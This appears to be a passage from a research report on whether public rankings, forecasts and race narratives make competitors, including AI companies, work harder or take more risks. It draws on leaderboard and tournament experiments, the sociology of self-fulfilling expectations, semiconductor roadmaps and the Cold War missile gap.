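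Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, varied whether competitors could see the rankings. They ran 44 contests on Kaggle, a website where organisations offer prizes for the most accurate predictions from a set of data. A public leaderboard on the site normally shows each team's scores as they come in. They invited five students to each contest, 220 in all. The students had ten days to estimate missing values of a mathematical function, and the most accurate in each contest won a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had no leaderboard.

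Contests with a leaderboard attracted about 39 entries each, compared with about 8 for those without one. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard, by 30% of the average best score.

The fivefold difference in entries probably overstates the effect of seeing rivals' scores. Lemus and Marshall write that the contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback, so players may not have seen their own scores either. Players who cannot tell whether their last entry was an improvement have less reason to submit another.

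Their second estimate avoids this problem, but it depends on a model of how contestants decide when to stop. They fitted the model to 57 large Kaggle contests, with an average prize of about $30,000, and calculated what would have happened if each team had seen only its own scores. By this calculation, a leaderboard increases the number of entries by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Strong teams keep working longer because they can see that they need to, while weak teams give up earlier. The leaderboard lowers the best score in about a fifth of the contests, because it can discourage teams that have fallen behind.

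The increase in entries is larger when strong teams' scores vary widely and the lead often changes. AI companies often overtake one another, so by this reasoning a leaderboard is more likely to encourage them than discourage them. The increase is also larger when each new attempt costs a lot relative to the prize. This is harder to judge for AI because nobody knows how large the prize is.

This is good evidence that publishing a ranking can make competitors work harder. The contests don't show whether the extra work reduces safety, because contestants had no safety tests to skip.

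### Working and cheating for rank alone

The Kaggle students had a prize to win, but rank can motivate people even when no money depends on it. For *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2013), Charness, Masclet and Villeval paid students in France a flat €1 per two-minute period to decode numbers into letters. They chose the task because it was boring, and left magazines in each cubicle for anyone who preferred to read. The 585 students worked in groups of three that changed every period.

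Students who never learned how they compared with the others decoded 23.15 items per period on average. Those who saw all three scores at the end of each period decoded 28.84, or 25% more, for the same pay. They did no work in 0.6% of periods, compared with 7.8% for students without the rankings.

Other students could spend part of their wage on changing the ranking. Some could buy fake output for their own score at 5 cents a unit, and others could pay the same price to remove a unit from a co-worker's score. About 35% of each group paid at least once, although in any one period only 15% bought fake output and 7% sabotaged someone. On average, those who paid spent between a fifth and just over a quarter of their wage for the period.

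Close contests encouraged both kinds of spending. Students paid more when they were tied with someone, and saboteurs mostly targeted the person just above them. The possibility of sabotage also discouraged honest work. Students who could be sabotaged decoded 25.51 items before any sabotage took effect, a drop that canceled more than half of the gain from showing the ranking.

More students sabotaged others when the ranking was more conspicuous. The share who did so at least once rose to 51% when the screen gave the best performer a gold medal and the worst a donkey hat. It was still 50% in a version with medals and hats where students saw their co-workers' scores with a random error of up to two units. This is weak evidence against the idea that leaderboards would do less harm if they published only approximate scores.

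The experiment does not show how much of the cheating the ranking caused, because Charness and colleagues had no group that could cheat without seeing the ranking. Presumably few people would pay to improve a score that nobody compares with anything. But the experiment also offered cheating as an official option, with a listed price and no penalty, which may have made it seem acceptable. Buying fake output is more like tuning a model to a leaderboard's test than cutting corners on safety, because it makes the ranking less accurate but puts nobody in danger.

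### Risks taken just behind the leaders

Weightlifters compete for far larger rewards, and they show how much risk they are taking by announcing each weight before they try to lift it. Only successful lifts count. A heavier weight can raise their score, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. An athlete makes six attempts in a competition and often moves several places between them, so they could compare the same person at different ranks on the same day. This separates the effect of rank from that of strength.

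Athletes attempted about 1.8 kg more when they were sixth than when they were first, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and athletes below about 17th place took no more risk than leaders. Athletes also attempted about 1.2 kg more if the rival ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and about 1.2 kg less if it was the other way round.

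Leaders also performed worse. For a given weight, an athlete in first place was at least 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than the same athlete in sixth. Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely reason, because the pattern remained after they accounted for tiredness and because success rates were lower at the more prestigious competitions.

If AI companies behaved like these athletes, those close behind the leader would take the most risk, and those too far back to catch up would take less. Genakos and Pagliero describe their result as an effect of revealing relative performance, but the ranking was always public, so they could not compare these competitions with ones where athletes did not know their rank. Unlike a weightlifter, who loses a chance of a medal when a risky lift fails, a company that takes risks with a dangerous model may harm other people.

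There is also evidence that being behind does not always lead people to take more risks. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams in two-stage contests with unequal starting positions. It found no support for the standard predictions that leaders try harder and sabotage their rivals, or that trailing teams take more risks. This result deserves some weight because companies are more like teams than lone athletes.

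### From small prizes to companies

The rewards for leading in AI are far larger than a £2 prize. Charness and colleagues argue that people who cheat for small stakes can be expected to cheat more for large ones. But larger stakes also give people more to lose. A company that releases a dangerous product can lose customers and face lawsuits, whereas the students who cheated paid 5 cents a unit and faced no punishment.

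Students may also respond to rank differently from people who compete for a living. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Seeing a ranking led professionals who were behind to take more risk, even when their pay did not depend on rank. Students took more risk only when they were paid for doing better than others. The results for students may therefore understate how managers in a competitive industry would react, or finance may attract people who are unusually sensitive to rank.

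The professionals in that experiment reacted to their rank even though the rankings were anonymous, according to *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions*. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an audience matters by publicly announcing the winners or the losers among 864 students and 330 finance professionals. Publicity made little difference to the professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk for private reasons.

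This comparison is especially relevant to AI companies because their managers can already test rivals' models. If they behave like Lindner and colleagues' professionals, a public leaderboard adds little to the pressure they already feel. However, a laboratory audience can only think better or worse of the person who lost, while a company's audience includes investors who can take their money elsewhere and engineers who can join a rival.

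Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. A player in the AI race experiment chooses Unsafe alone and in under two minutes, while a decision to shorten a safety test may pass through managers, lawyers and a board over several weeks. These people might restrain one another, or each might assume that someone else is responsible for safety. The experiments with individuals don't show which is more likely.

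Another limitation of the AI race experiment is that its players risked only their own earnings. Many people who would accept a 60% chance of losing £2 would not accept the same chance of hurting someone else, so the experiment may overstate how much risk companies would take. It may instead understate that risk, because a company bears only part of the harm from a disaster, while a player bears the whole loss.

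### An experiment on publication itself

A direct test of the publication effect could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's race by giving randomly chosen players a head start, so that their standing no longer depends on how reckless they had been. The test would also need other participants to play investors, whose money would speed up whichever company received it. Investors would earn more for backing the winner.

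The researcher would assign each race at random to one of three conditions:

- Players see only their own progress, and investors see nobody's.
- Players see one another's progress, but investors still do not.
- Players and investors all see everyone's progress.

The second condition roughly describes AI companies that can test each other's models when there are no public rankings. The effect of publication is the difference in Unsafe choices between the second and third conditions, among players with the same head start. The difference between the first and second conditions is the effect of competitors' own knowledge, which most of the race models address.

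Two other rules should change. A setback should harm everyone in the race, and some bystanders too, so that players decide whether to endanger others. The display should not reveal whether a rival chose Safe or Unsafe, because leaderboards do not reveal such choices. With fixed steps of 1 and 1.5, players could work out a rival's choice from its position, so each choice could instead move a player by a random distance that averages 1 step for Safe and 1.5 for Unsafe.

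The researcher should plan to analyse close races and one-sided races separately. In Armstrong's model, leaders who can see a close rival become less careful, and those who can see that they are far ahead become more careful. If real players did the same, publication could change almost everyone's behaviour and still have an average effect of zero.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the original, which had between 97 and 136 players in each group. The standard deviation of the share of Unsafe choices across those players was about 0.24. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 360 players per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. The true number would be higher because players in the same race influence each other. Fernández Domingos and Han paid each person at most £7, so 1,080 players would cost less than £8,000, plus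 the investors' pay. Teams of professionals would represent companies better but would cost much more.

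## The sociology of predictions that help make themselves true

A ranking led the participants in these experiments to work harder or take more risks. In a real industry, a public claim about who is ahead might also help make itself true. If investors and engineers believe a company will win the AI race, they may bring it the money and skills it needs to win. Sociologists use *performativity* to mean the capacity of a description, model or prediction to change what it describes. They have studied it mostly through case histories, which can't show what would have happened without the prediction.

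### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his best-known example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing prompts depositors to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. The opposite is a self-defeating prophecy, which *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) defines as a prediction that prevents what it predicts.

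By Merton's definition, a leaderboard is a self-fulfilling prophecy if it wrongly ranks a company first and the money that follows makes that company the best. A leaderboard that correctly ranks the best company first does not meet the definition, even if the company stays there for years.

Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, replied that a forecaster can take this reaction into account. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of this argument.

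Let p be the published probability that company X will have the best model at the end of the year, and f(p) the actual probability once everyone has reacted to the forecast. The forecast is self-consistent if p = f(p). Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If a forecaster publishes 80%, the actual chance becomes 60%. Correcting the forecast to 60% lowers the chance to 50%, and correcting it to 50% lowers the chance to 45%. Further corrections move the forecast toward 40%, which is self-consistent because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

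This formula is an example of what *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls drift, in which publishing a forecast moves the true probability part of the way towards it. Here X's chance would have been 40% without any forecast, and publication moves it halfway to the forecast. An honest forecast of 40% therefore leaves the chance unchanged, while an exaggerated forecast raises it by half the exaggeration.

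A self-consistent forecast always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1. There may be several self-consistent forecasts. For example, if X's success depends heavily on attracting believers, the response might be f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, for which 0%, 50% and 100% are all self-consistent. A forecaster who announced either 0% or 100% would then be right, so a good forecasting record doesn't show that the forecaster had no influence.

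Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose X has a 90% chance before any forecast is published, but publishing that figure makes its staff relax and its rivals work harder. The formula for such reversals in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* implies that publishing 90% cuts the chance to 64%. A published forecast would have to be about 78% to match the resulting chance.

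Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because people react to it. Imagine a government that will intervene if forecasters put the chance of a serious AI accident at 50% or more. The chance is 70% if it does nothing and 10% if it intervenes. Any forecast below 50% is too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. A forecaster who warns of a 70% risk will usually look foolish afterwards, even though the warning cut the risk to 10%.

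According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel, think the 1954 result hardly ever applies because real social reactions are so rarely continuous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data.

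Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can deal with sudden jumps by choosing randomly between forecasts. In the accident example, the forecaster could publish 49.9% in two-thirds of a long series of similar cases and 50% in the rest. Accidents would then happen in half of the cases, matching the forecasts almost perfectly on average, but the forecasts would be useless for telling dangerous cases from safe ones. Perdomo proves that this can happen in general, so forecasts may pass every such test of accuracy while explaining none of the differences between outcomes.

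Perdomo's work belongs to *performative prediction*, a branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions affect the data they later learn from. For example, a video site that predicts you will like a video shows it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such a model can become more accurate either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

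A forecaster of the AI race faces the same temptation. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the usual squared-error score has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.1p, where lower is better, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that X has no chance. X then has a 20% chance, so the forecast is wrong, but it scores better than the self-consistent 40% because a 20% event is easier to predict than a 40% one. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* concerns this conflict between accuracy scores and honest forecasts.

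### Promises that become requirements

Most expectations about technology are less precise than a probability. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who studied how new technologies develop, described a cycle in which a promise turns into an obligation. Van Lente developed the idea in his thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), drawing partly on the worldwide race for high-definition television.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, outline the cycle. Researchers or companies first make a vague promise about what a technology could do. If funders and managers accept it, they turn it into specific requirements and set aside money and staff to meet them. This gives the developers a protected space to work on something that cannot yet survive in the market. Their results lead to new promises, and after several rounds the gap between the promise and the technology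 may shrink.

Suppose an AI company convinces investors that its agents will do a month's work unsupervised by next year, and its managers then treat that date as a deadline. Boards at rival companies may ask why they have no such agent planned, so the promise can also put pressure on companies that never made it. If investors expect a capability by a certain date but no particular amount of testing, a company that is running late can cut testing most easily. A forecast could therefore lead companies to cut corners even if it did not rank them.

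*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped establish expectations as a field of research. According to a founding article quoted by Nerlich (2017), expectations attract allies such as investors, regulators and users, define roles, and create mutual obligations. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can make a new technology seem necessary. A chipmaker, a power company and an AI developer may each invest because they expect the others to. If the chipmaker and the power company doubted that demand would come, the developer could lack the chips and electricity it needed to prove them wrong.

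High expectations can attract money to a technology without making it work, whereas a bank can fail because enough people believe it will. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. High hopes had brought the field investment, but human immune systems still rejected the tissue, and researchers worried about passing animal diseases to patients. Enthusiasm had faded by the time of the interviews.

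AI lies between these cases. More money buys more chips and researchers, which usually improve a model, so investment can partly bring about the success that investors expected. But a company may spend the money on an approach that fails. Promises that are too vague can even delay investment. In some areas of nanotechnology, companies waited for one another because nobody had worked out what customers would want.

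The strongest believers in a technology's promise often know the technology less well than others do. Brown and Michael draw on the *certainty trough*, an idea the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed in a study of nuclear missile guidance. People who use technical knowledge without producing it are the most confident in it. Those who produce it see its flaws and are uncertain, and outsiders who oppose the technology or are committed to a different one also doubt it.

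For AI rankings, the confident group would include investors, officials and journalists who rely on scores but do not test models themselves. The Taiwanese article that treated a betting price as a measure of companies' technical strength fits this pattern. Willison also fits the pattern, since he used the models every day and distrusted Arena's order. These are only two examples, and Brown and Michael's interviews were a small sample from another field.

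Brown and Michael also found that the same scientist could be cautious as a researcher and very confident as an entrepreneur. The chief executive of an AI company may likewise know about a model's weaknesses but sound certain when raising money, so people who treat executives' public forecasts as inside information can be misled. Entrepreneurs can profit when a promise raises the share price, while investors and patients suffer most if it fails years later. Users become less confident after enough disappointments, so a bold forecast may have less effect in an industry whose earlier forecasts proved wrong.

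### Four ways to use a claim that a company leads

In a 2006 book about financial models, MacKenzie distinguished models that people merely use from models whose use has effects, which may make the world more like the model or less like it. His main case was a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price. After economists published the formula in 1973, traders began to use it, and market prices moved closer to its results. After the stock market crash of 1987, prices moved away from them again.

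The same distinctions apply to the claim that "company X leads".

| MacKenzie's term | What happens | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People use the claim | Investors cite X's first place in their reports but invest as they would have without it |
| Effective performativity | Using the claim changes something | Investors give more money to every leading AI company, but X's lead stays the same |
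| Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes | The claim becomes truer | Engineers and money move to X because of the ranking, and X's next model is further ahead |
| Counterperformativity | The claim becomes less true | X relaxes or its rivals work harder because of the ranking, and X loses its lead |

A change counts as an effect of publishing a ranking or forecast only if it would not have happened anyway. For example, a company that came first partly by luck will tend to fall back, so it might lose first place even if its rivals don't react to the ranking.

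Observers also need to specify which claim has become truer. Law schools have learned to manage the figures behind their rankings, and an AI company can similarly tune its models to please Arena's voters. Doing so makes it truer that the company ranks first on Arena, but not necessarily that it has the best model.

A report on a race can make its own claim about the leader false while making its claim about the race true. Suppose a newspaper reports that company X is far ahead in a fierce race, and X's rivals respond by working harder and catch up. X is then no longer far ahead, but the race is fiercer. The fiercer race matters more for AI safety than the change in X's position. A ranking could make all the companies hurry even if it left their order unchanged or reversed it every month.

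### Talking a race into existence

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the risks of describing AI as a race from those of an actual race. A real race can encourage competitors to cut corners on safety. Talk of a race can start a real one if each side prepares to compete because it believes the other is already doing so. They acknowledge, however, that companies were already competing for a limited number of researchers and that China had announced plans to lead the world in AI.

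Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes further, arguing that American companies have exaggerated a race with China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind the article, so it does not independently confirm his earlier argument.

Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need to do. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI. The race claim may therefore have been false about the Chinese government and partly true about Chinese companies, which would make it an imperfect example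 of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

A little evidence suggests that the claim affects people in China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the new American AI plan, which described the United States as being in a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. A race claim could fulfil itself in this way, but this is one person's account of a political debate and isn't tied to any particular decision.

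Transformer's other examples show that the race claim is useful to the people who make it. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

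Sometimes the race claim only justifies a decision after the fact. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. His adviser David Sacks then said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1's release can hardly have caused the decision. In MacKenzie's terms, Sacks used a claim about standing, but it did not produce the policy he was defending.

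### Belief or money

Researchers assert performativity more often than they demonstrate it. They can easily show that people repeated a prediction and then acted as it suggested, but those people may have acted for other reasons. AI companies, for example, would want customers, contracts and light regulation even if nobody called their business a race.

MacKenzie's options case has the same difficulty. The pricing formula assumed that trading cost nothing, and trading became cheaper as the market grew, so prices would probably have moved somewhat closer to the formula even if no trader had used it. Mollick (2006) similarly questions the widespread view that Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, is the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

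American defence spending on AI is similarly hard to interpret. According to Transformer, the Department of Defense's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the companies Palantir and Scale AI were warning officials about China. The warnings may have contributed to the increase. But AI also improved a great deal in those years, and the department might have wanted more of it even without any concern about China.

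However, beliefs can create material incentives, so incentives can't fully replace belief as an explanation. A company that exaggerates the Chinese threat to win a contract may not believe its own warning, but an official has to find it convincing enough to pay. Money alone can then explain the company's conduct, but not the official's. The two explanations predict different outcomes if officials learn that a rival is weaker than they thought. Spending should fall if belief was driving it, unless contractors and politicians who now depend on the money manage to protect it.

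Recent work has not settled whether AI forecasts help make themselves true. In a series from the University of Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project, experts warned that describing AI as an arms race could become self-fulfilling and narrow governments' choices, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The article gives no measurement of this possible effect.

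Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply the idea to predictions that AI could escape human control. They reviewed 81 academic papers and concluded that such scenarios are "highly performative" and resemble hype. As evidence of influence, they cite a speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated a public warning about extinction from AI, and they note that similar fears shaped the Californian safety bill. But California's governor rejected the bill, and the leading AI companies kept training larger models after a prominent open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause. These cases show that the predictions attracted attention, but they are much weaker evidence that the predictions changed what companies did.

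A claim about standing that later proved false would better test whether such claims affect the race. If a government or company sped up because it mistakenly believed a rival was ahead, the rival's true position could not explain the response.

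## Semiconductor roadmaps and the missile gap as historical evidence

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. It was actually behind, so the "missile gap" shows how a false public claim about a rival's standing can affect a race. In the semiconductor industry, chipmakers planned for decades around published forecasts, known as roadmaps, of how fast their technology would improve, and many engineers believe these forecasts helped set the pace.

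### From Moore's observation to a shared timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, studied how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components lowers that cost until defects ruin so many chips that it rises again. The number of components that minimized the cost had been doubling about every year. Moore predicted that it would keep doubling for ten more years, from about 64 to 65,000.

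In 1975 Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Other people later came up with the popular version of "Moore's law", a doubling every 18 months. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuit patterns on chips, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that Moore's simple observation gradually became an expectation that companies had to meet or risk falling behind. The Computer History Museum's page about the prediction, *1965*, calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

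The industry wrote its first formal timetables in response to Japanese competition. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that American chipmakers were rapidly losing ground and called this a national security problem. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang) recounts that fourteen American chipmakers then formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm 2009) reports that the government agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget, and that the consortium turned away the Japanese company NEC. A report about American chipmakers' relative standing therefore helped create the organisation that later led the industry's planning.

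A roadmap is a shared, dated list of technical targets that an industry publishes and plans by. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the process from inside SEMATECH, which Spencer ran. In April 1991 nearly 100 people from companies, universities and the government discussed whether American firms could reach by 2000 a chip generation planned for later. They concluded it was feasible, though others in the industry doubted it would pay. In November 1992 about 200 specialists met in Texas to finish a 15-year plan. It gave targets for every third year up to 2007, including the size of the smallest feature on a chip and the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon.

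The 1994 update extended the plan to 2010. Some experts doubted the industry could keep up with Moore's law for that long, but the participants could not agree on how to forecast a slowdown, so the organisers assumed there would be none.

The last national roadmap came out in 1997. From 1998, industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan worked on an international one. According to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), its last official edition, which was incomplete, dates from 2012, and Intel and other companies reportedly withdrew around then. A broader roadmap, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, replaced it in 2016.

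### Why companies aimed at the same date

Each new generation of chip manufacturing, called a technology node, made the smallest features about 30% smaller, so a circuit took up about half as much silicon. For each generation, manufacturers needed new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings, etching equipment and measuring tools, which mostly came from different suppliers.

A supplier that finished two years before the others would have few customers, and one that finished two years late could delay the whole generation of chips. If a generation needs ten new technologies, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready in a given year, the chance that all ten are ready is 35%. With a shared timetable, suppliers can start early enough to finish together, and the industry can put extra research into whichever technology is likely to be late. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the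 roadmap at about $1 million a year. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the government used it to help decide which research to fund.

Coordination made a fast pace possible, and Flamm thinks companies kept it up because they feared their rivals. Even before the roadmaps, companies followed Moore's law because they expected competitors to follow it, whether or not that schedule was the most profitable. Later, as factories and research became more expensive, people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower cycle. But a company that slowed down gained no competitive advantage if everyone else did too, and could lose a great deal if they did not.

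For example, suppose two chipmakers each earn 10 if both slow down and 7 if both keep going. If only one slows down, it earns 2 and its rival earns 9. Both would be better off slowing down together, but each should slow down only if it is more than 83% sure its rival will too.

The roadmaps did not provide that confidence. In the 2000s, successive editions forecast a two-year cycle for the next few nodes and a return to a three-year cycle after that. When that time came, companies mostly kept to two years. They treated the published dates more as deadlines than as permission to slow down, because being early risked less than being late.

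### Whether the roadmap sped up the industry

Until about 1995, the semiconductor industry introduced a new manufacturing node roughly every three years. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten this to two years for its members, and the industry kept roughly that pace from the mid-1990s until 2014. Flamm concluded in 2009 that explicit coordination appeared to have changed the pace of innovation, and he repeated this view in later work.

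The change made a large difference to costs. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly over the long run, so halving the area of a transistor roughly halved its cost. Halving the cost every three years lowers it by about 21% a year, while halving it every two years lowers it by about 29% a year. Over 12 years, the three-year cycle cuts the cost to a sixteenth and the two-year cycle cuts it to a sixty-fourth.

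The shorter cycle had a smaller effect on the price of finished chips. After adjusting for quality, Flamm found that microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. He attributes roughly half of the decline in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and perhaps a sixth to a third of that half to the shorter cycle. The shorter cycle therefore accounts for about 8% to 17% of the total decline. This understates its full value, because smaller transistors also made chips faster. However, the roadmap may deserve only part of the credit, since other factors may also have shortened the cycle.

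The dates give some reason for doubt, because the 1994 roadmap still scheduled a new node every three years while companies got further and further ahead of it.

| Smallest feature in the 1994 roadmap | Scheduled year | Year Intel reached a similar node | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2002 | 2 |
| 100 nanometres | 2007 | 2004 (90 nanometres) | 3 |
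| 70 nanometres | 2010 | 2006 (65 nanometres) | 4 |

The comparison is approximate because the scheduled years are for memory chips and Intel's are for microprocessors. Even so, the published date of 1998 cannot explain why the 250-nanometre node arrived in 1997. The industry adopted a two-year schedule in its 1997 roadmap, after the acceleration had begun. SEMATECH's earlier two-year goal may have contributed to the acceleration, as may the work of finding and filling gaps in the technology, but both are effects of cooperation more than of publishing a target.

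Even the date of the acceleration is disputed. The industry's roadmaps first placed it in 1995, but editions after 2004 moved it to 1998. The later date would make it easier to credit the 1997 roadmap with the acceleration. Flamm, however, finds the case for the mid-1990s more persuasive.

Intel also had its own reasons to hurry. After it left the memory business in 1985, its manufacturing fell behind, and by 1991 it was reaching new nodes three years after the memory makers. It then introduced a node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and caught up in 1997. Intel might have done the same without any roadmap, and its rivals would then have had to speed up too. Competition between Intel and AMD may also explain some of the fall in prices.

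Nobody can observe how the same industry would have developed without a roadmap, and Flamm acknowledges that global competition was growing at the time. His evidence makes it plausible that SEMATECH and the roadmap sped up progress, but it does not separate their effect from that of competition.

### How much the forecasts mattered

The historian Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed Moore's law as a strategy to drive innovation, sell his companies' chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed suitable materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted it throughout the industry and set up the national and international roadmaps. In Lécuyer's view, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

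If this is right, the forecast influenced other companies, and Intel benefited from making it. Suppliers had good reason to believe the forecast because Intel was a large customer that could help make it true. An outsider who published the same forecast might have had much less effect.

Mollick shows that Moore's law appears accurate in large part because it was revised. Moore's chart of the most complex chips had no points for 1965 to 1968, because chips from those years fell below the trend. The 1975 revision relied on a new kind of memory chip that soon failed commercially. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick calculated a doubling time of about 26 months, and people called that pace Moore's law too. If the target keeps changing to match what companies have achieved, their success in meeting it is poor evidence that the target drove their progress.

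But Mollick's history supports the idea that companies feared being late. In the early 1980s, most American firms tried ambitious designs for 64-kilobit memory chips and ran into delays. In earlier years, such delays could have held back the whole generation of chips, but this time Japanese firms used simpler designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took control of it. American companies could see from their lost sales that they were behind, without any published forecast or ranking.

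Tuomi goes further in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, arguing that the law neither described the industry accurately nor drove it. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33 months, and about every 54 months across the early Pentium families. If the number had doubled every 18 months from 2,250 in 1971, as the popular version of the law predicts, it would have reached about 1.5 billion in 2000, but Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million.

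Moore's own two-year version is much closer, predicting about 52 million. Even an inaccurate law could still have influenced companies, since a company can work hard to meet a deadline and miss it. Tuomi's better argument is that demand for chips kept coming from inventions elsewhere, such as personal computers and the internet. Without that demand, chip companies could not have paid for such rapid progress, whatever they believed about Moore's law.

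Tuomi also accepts that expectations affected what companies did. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, then at Fairchild, sold chips for less than they cost to make because he expected the cost to fall quickly. Other companies later did the same. But Noyce did this before Moore published his prediction, so the industry's confidence in falling costs did not begin with Moore's law.

The end of the two-year cycle shows the limits of a published expectation. In 2005 Intel expected to cut costs by moving to larger silicon wafers at a node it reached in 2012, but the larger wafers never arrived. After 2014 Intel needed about five years to reach its next node. The graphics chip companies Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation when smaller transistors stopped becoming reliably cheaper. All three companies still faced competition, but the old schedule had become too difficult or too expensive to keep.

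Despite these objections, planning together probably helped chipmakers and their suppliers move faster in the 1990s and 2000s, when faster progress was feasible and customers would pay for it. The evidence that publishing the dates had an effect of its own is much weaker. The objections do refute the broader claim that Moore's law drove 50 years of progress.

### A missile gap in the wrong direction

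In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans reasonably concluded that the Soviet Union had taken an early lead in large rockets, but they wrongly assumed that it would quickly build hundreds of missiles.

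American intelligence agencies repeatedly changed their estimates:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

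The Soviet Union actually had about four ICBMs in September 1961. The United States had several dozen by the end of that year, as well as missiles on submarines and a much larger bomber force.

The early estimates were so high partly because analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would want that many. But the first Soviet ICBM was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a large, exposed launch pad, so Soviet leaders deployed only a few and waited for a better model. Meanwhile the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to gain influence by appearing to be ahead.

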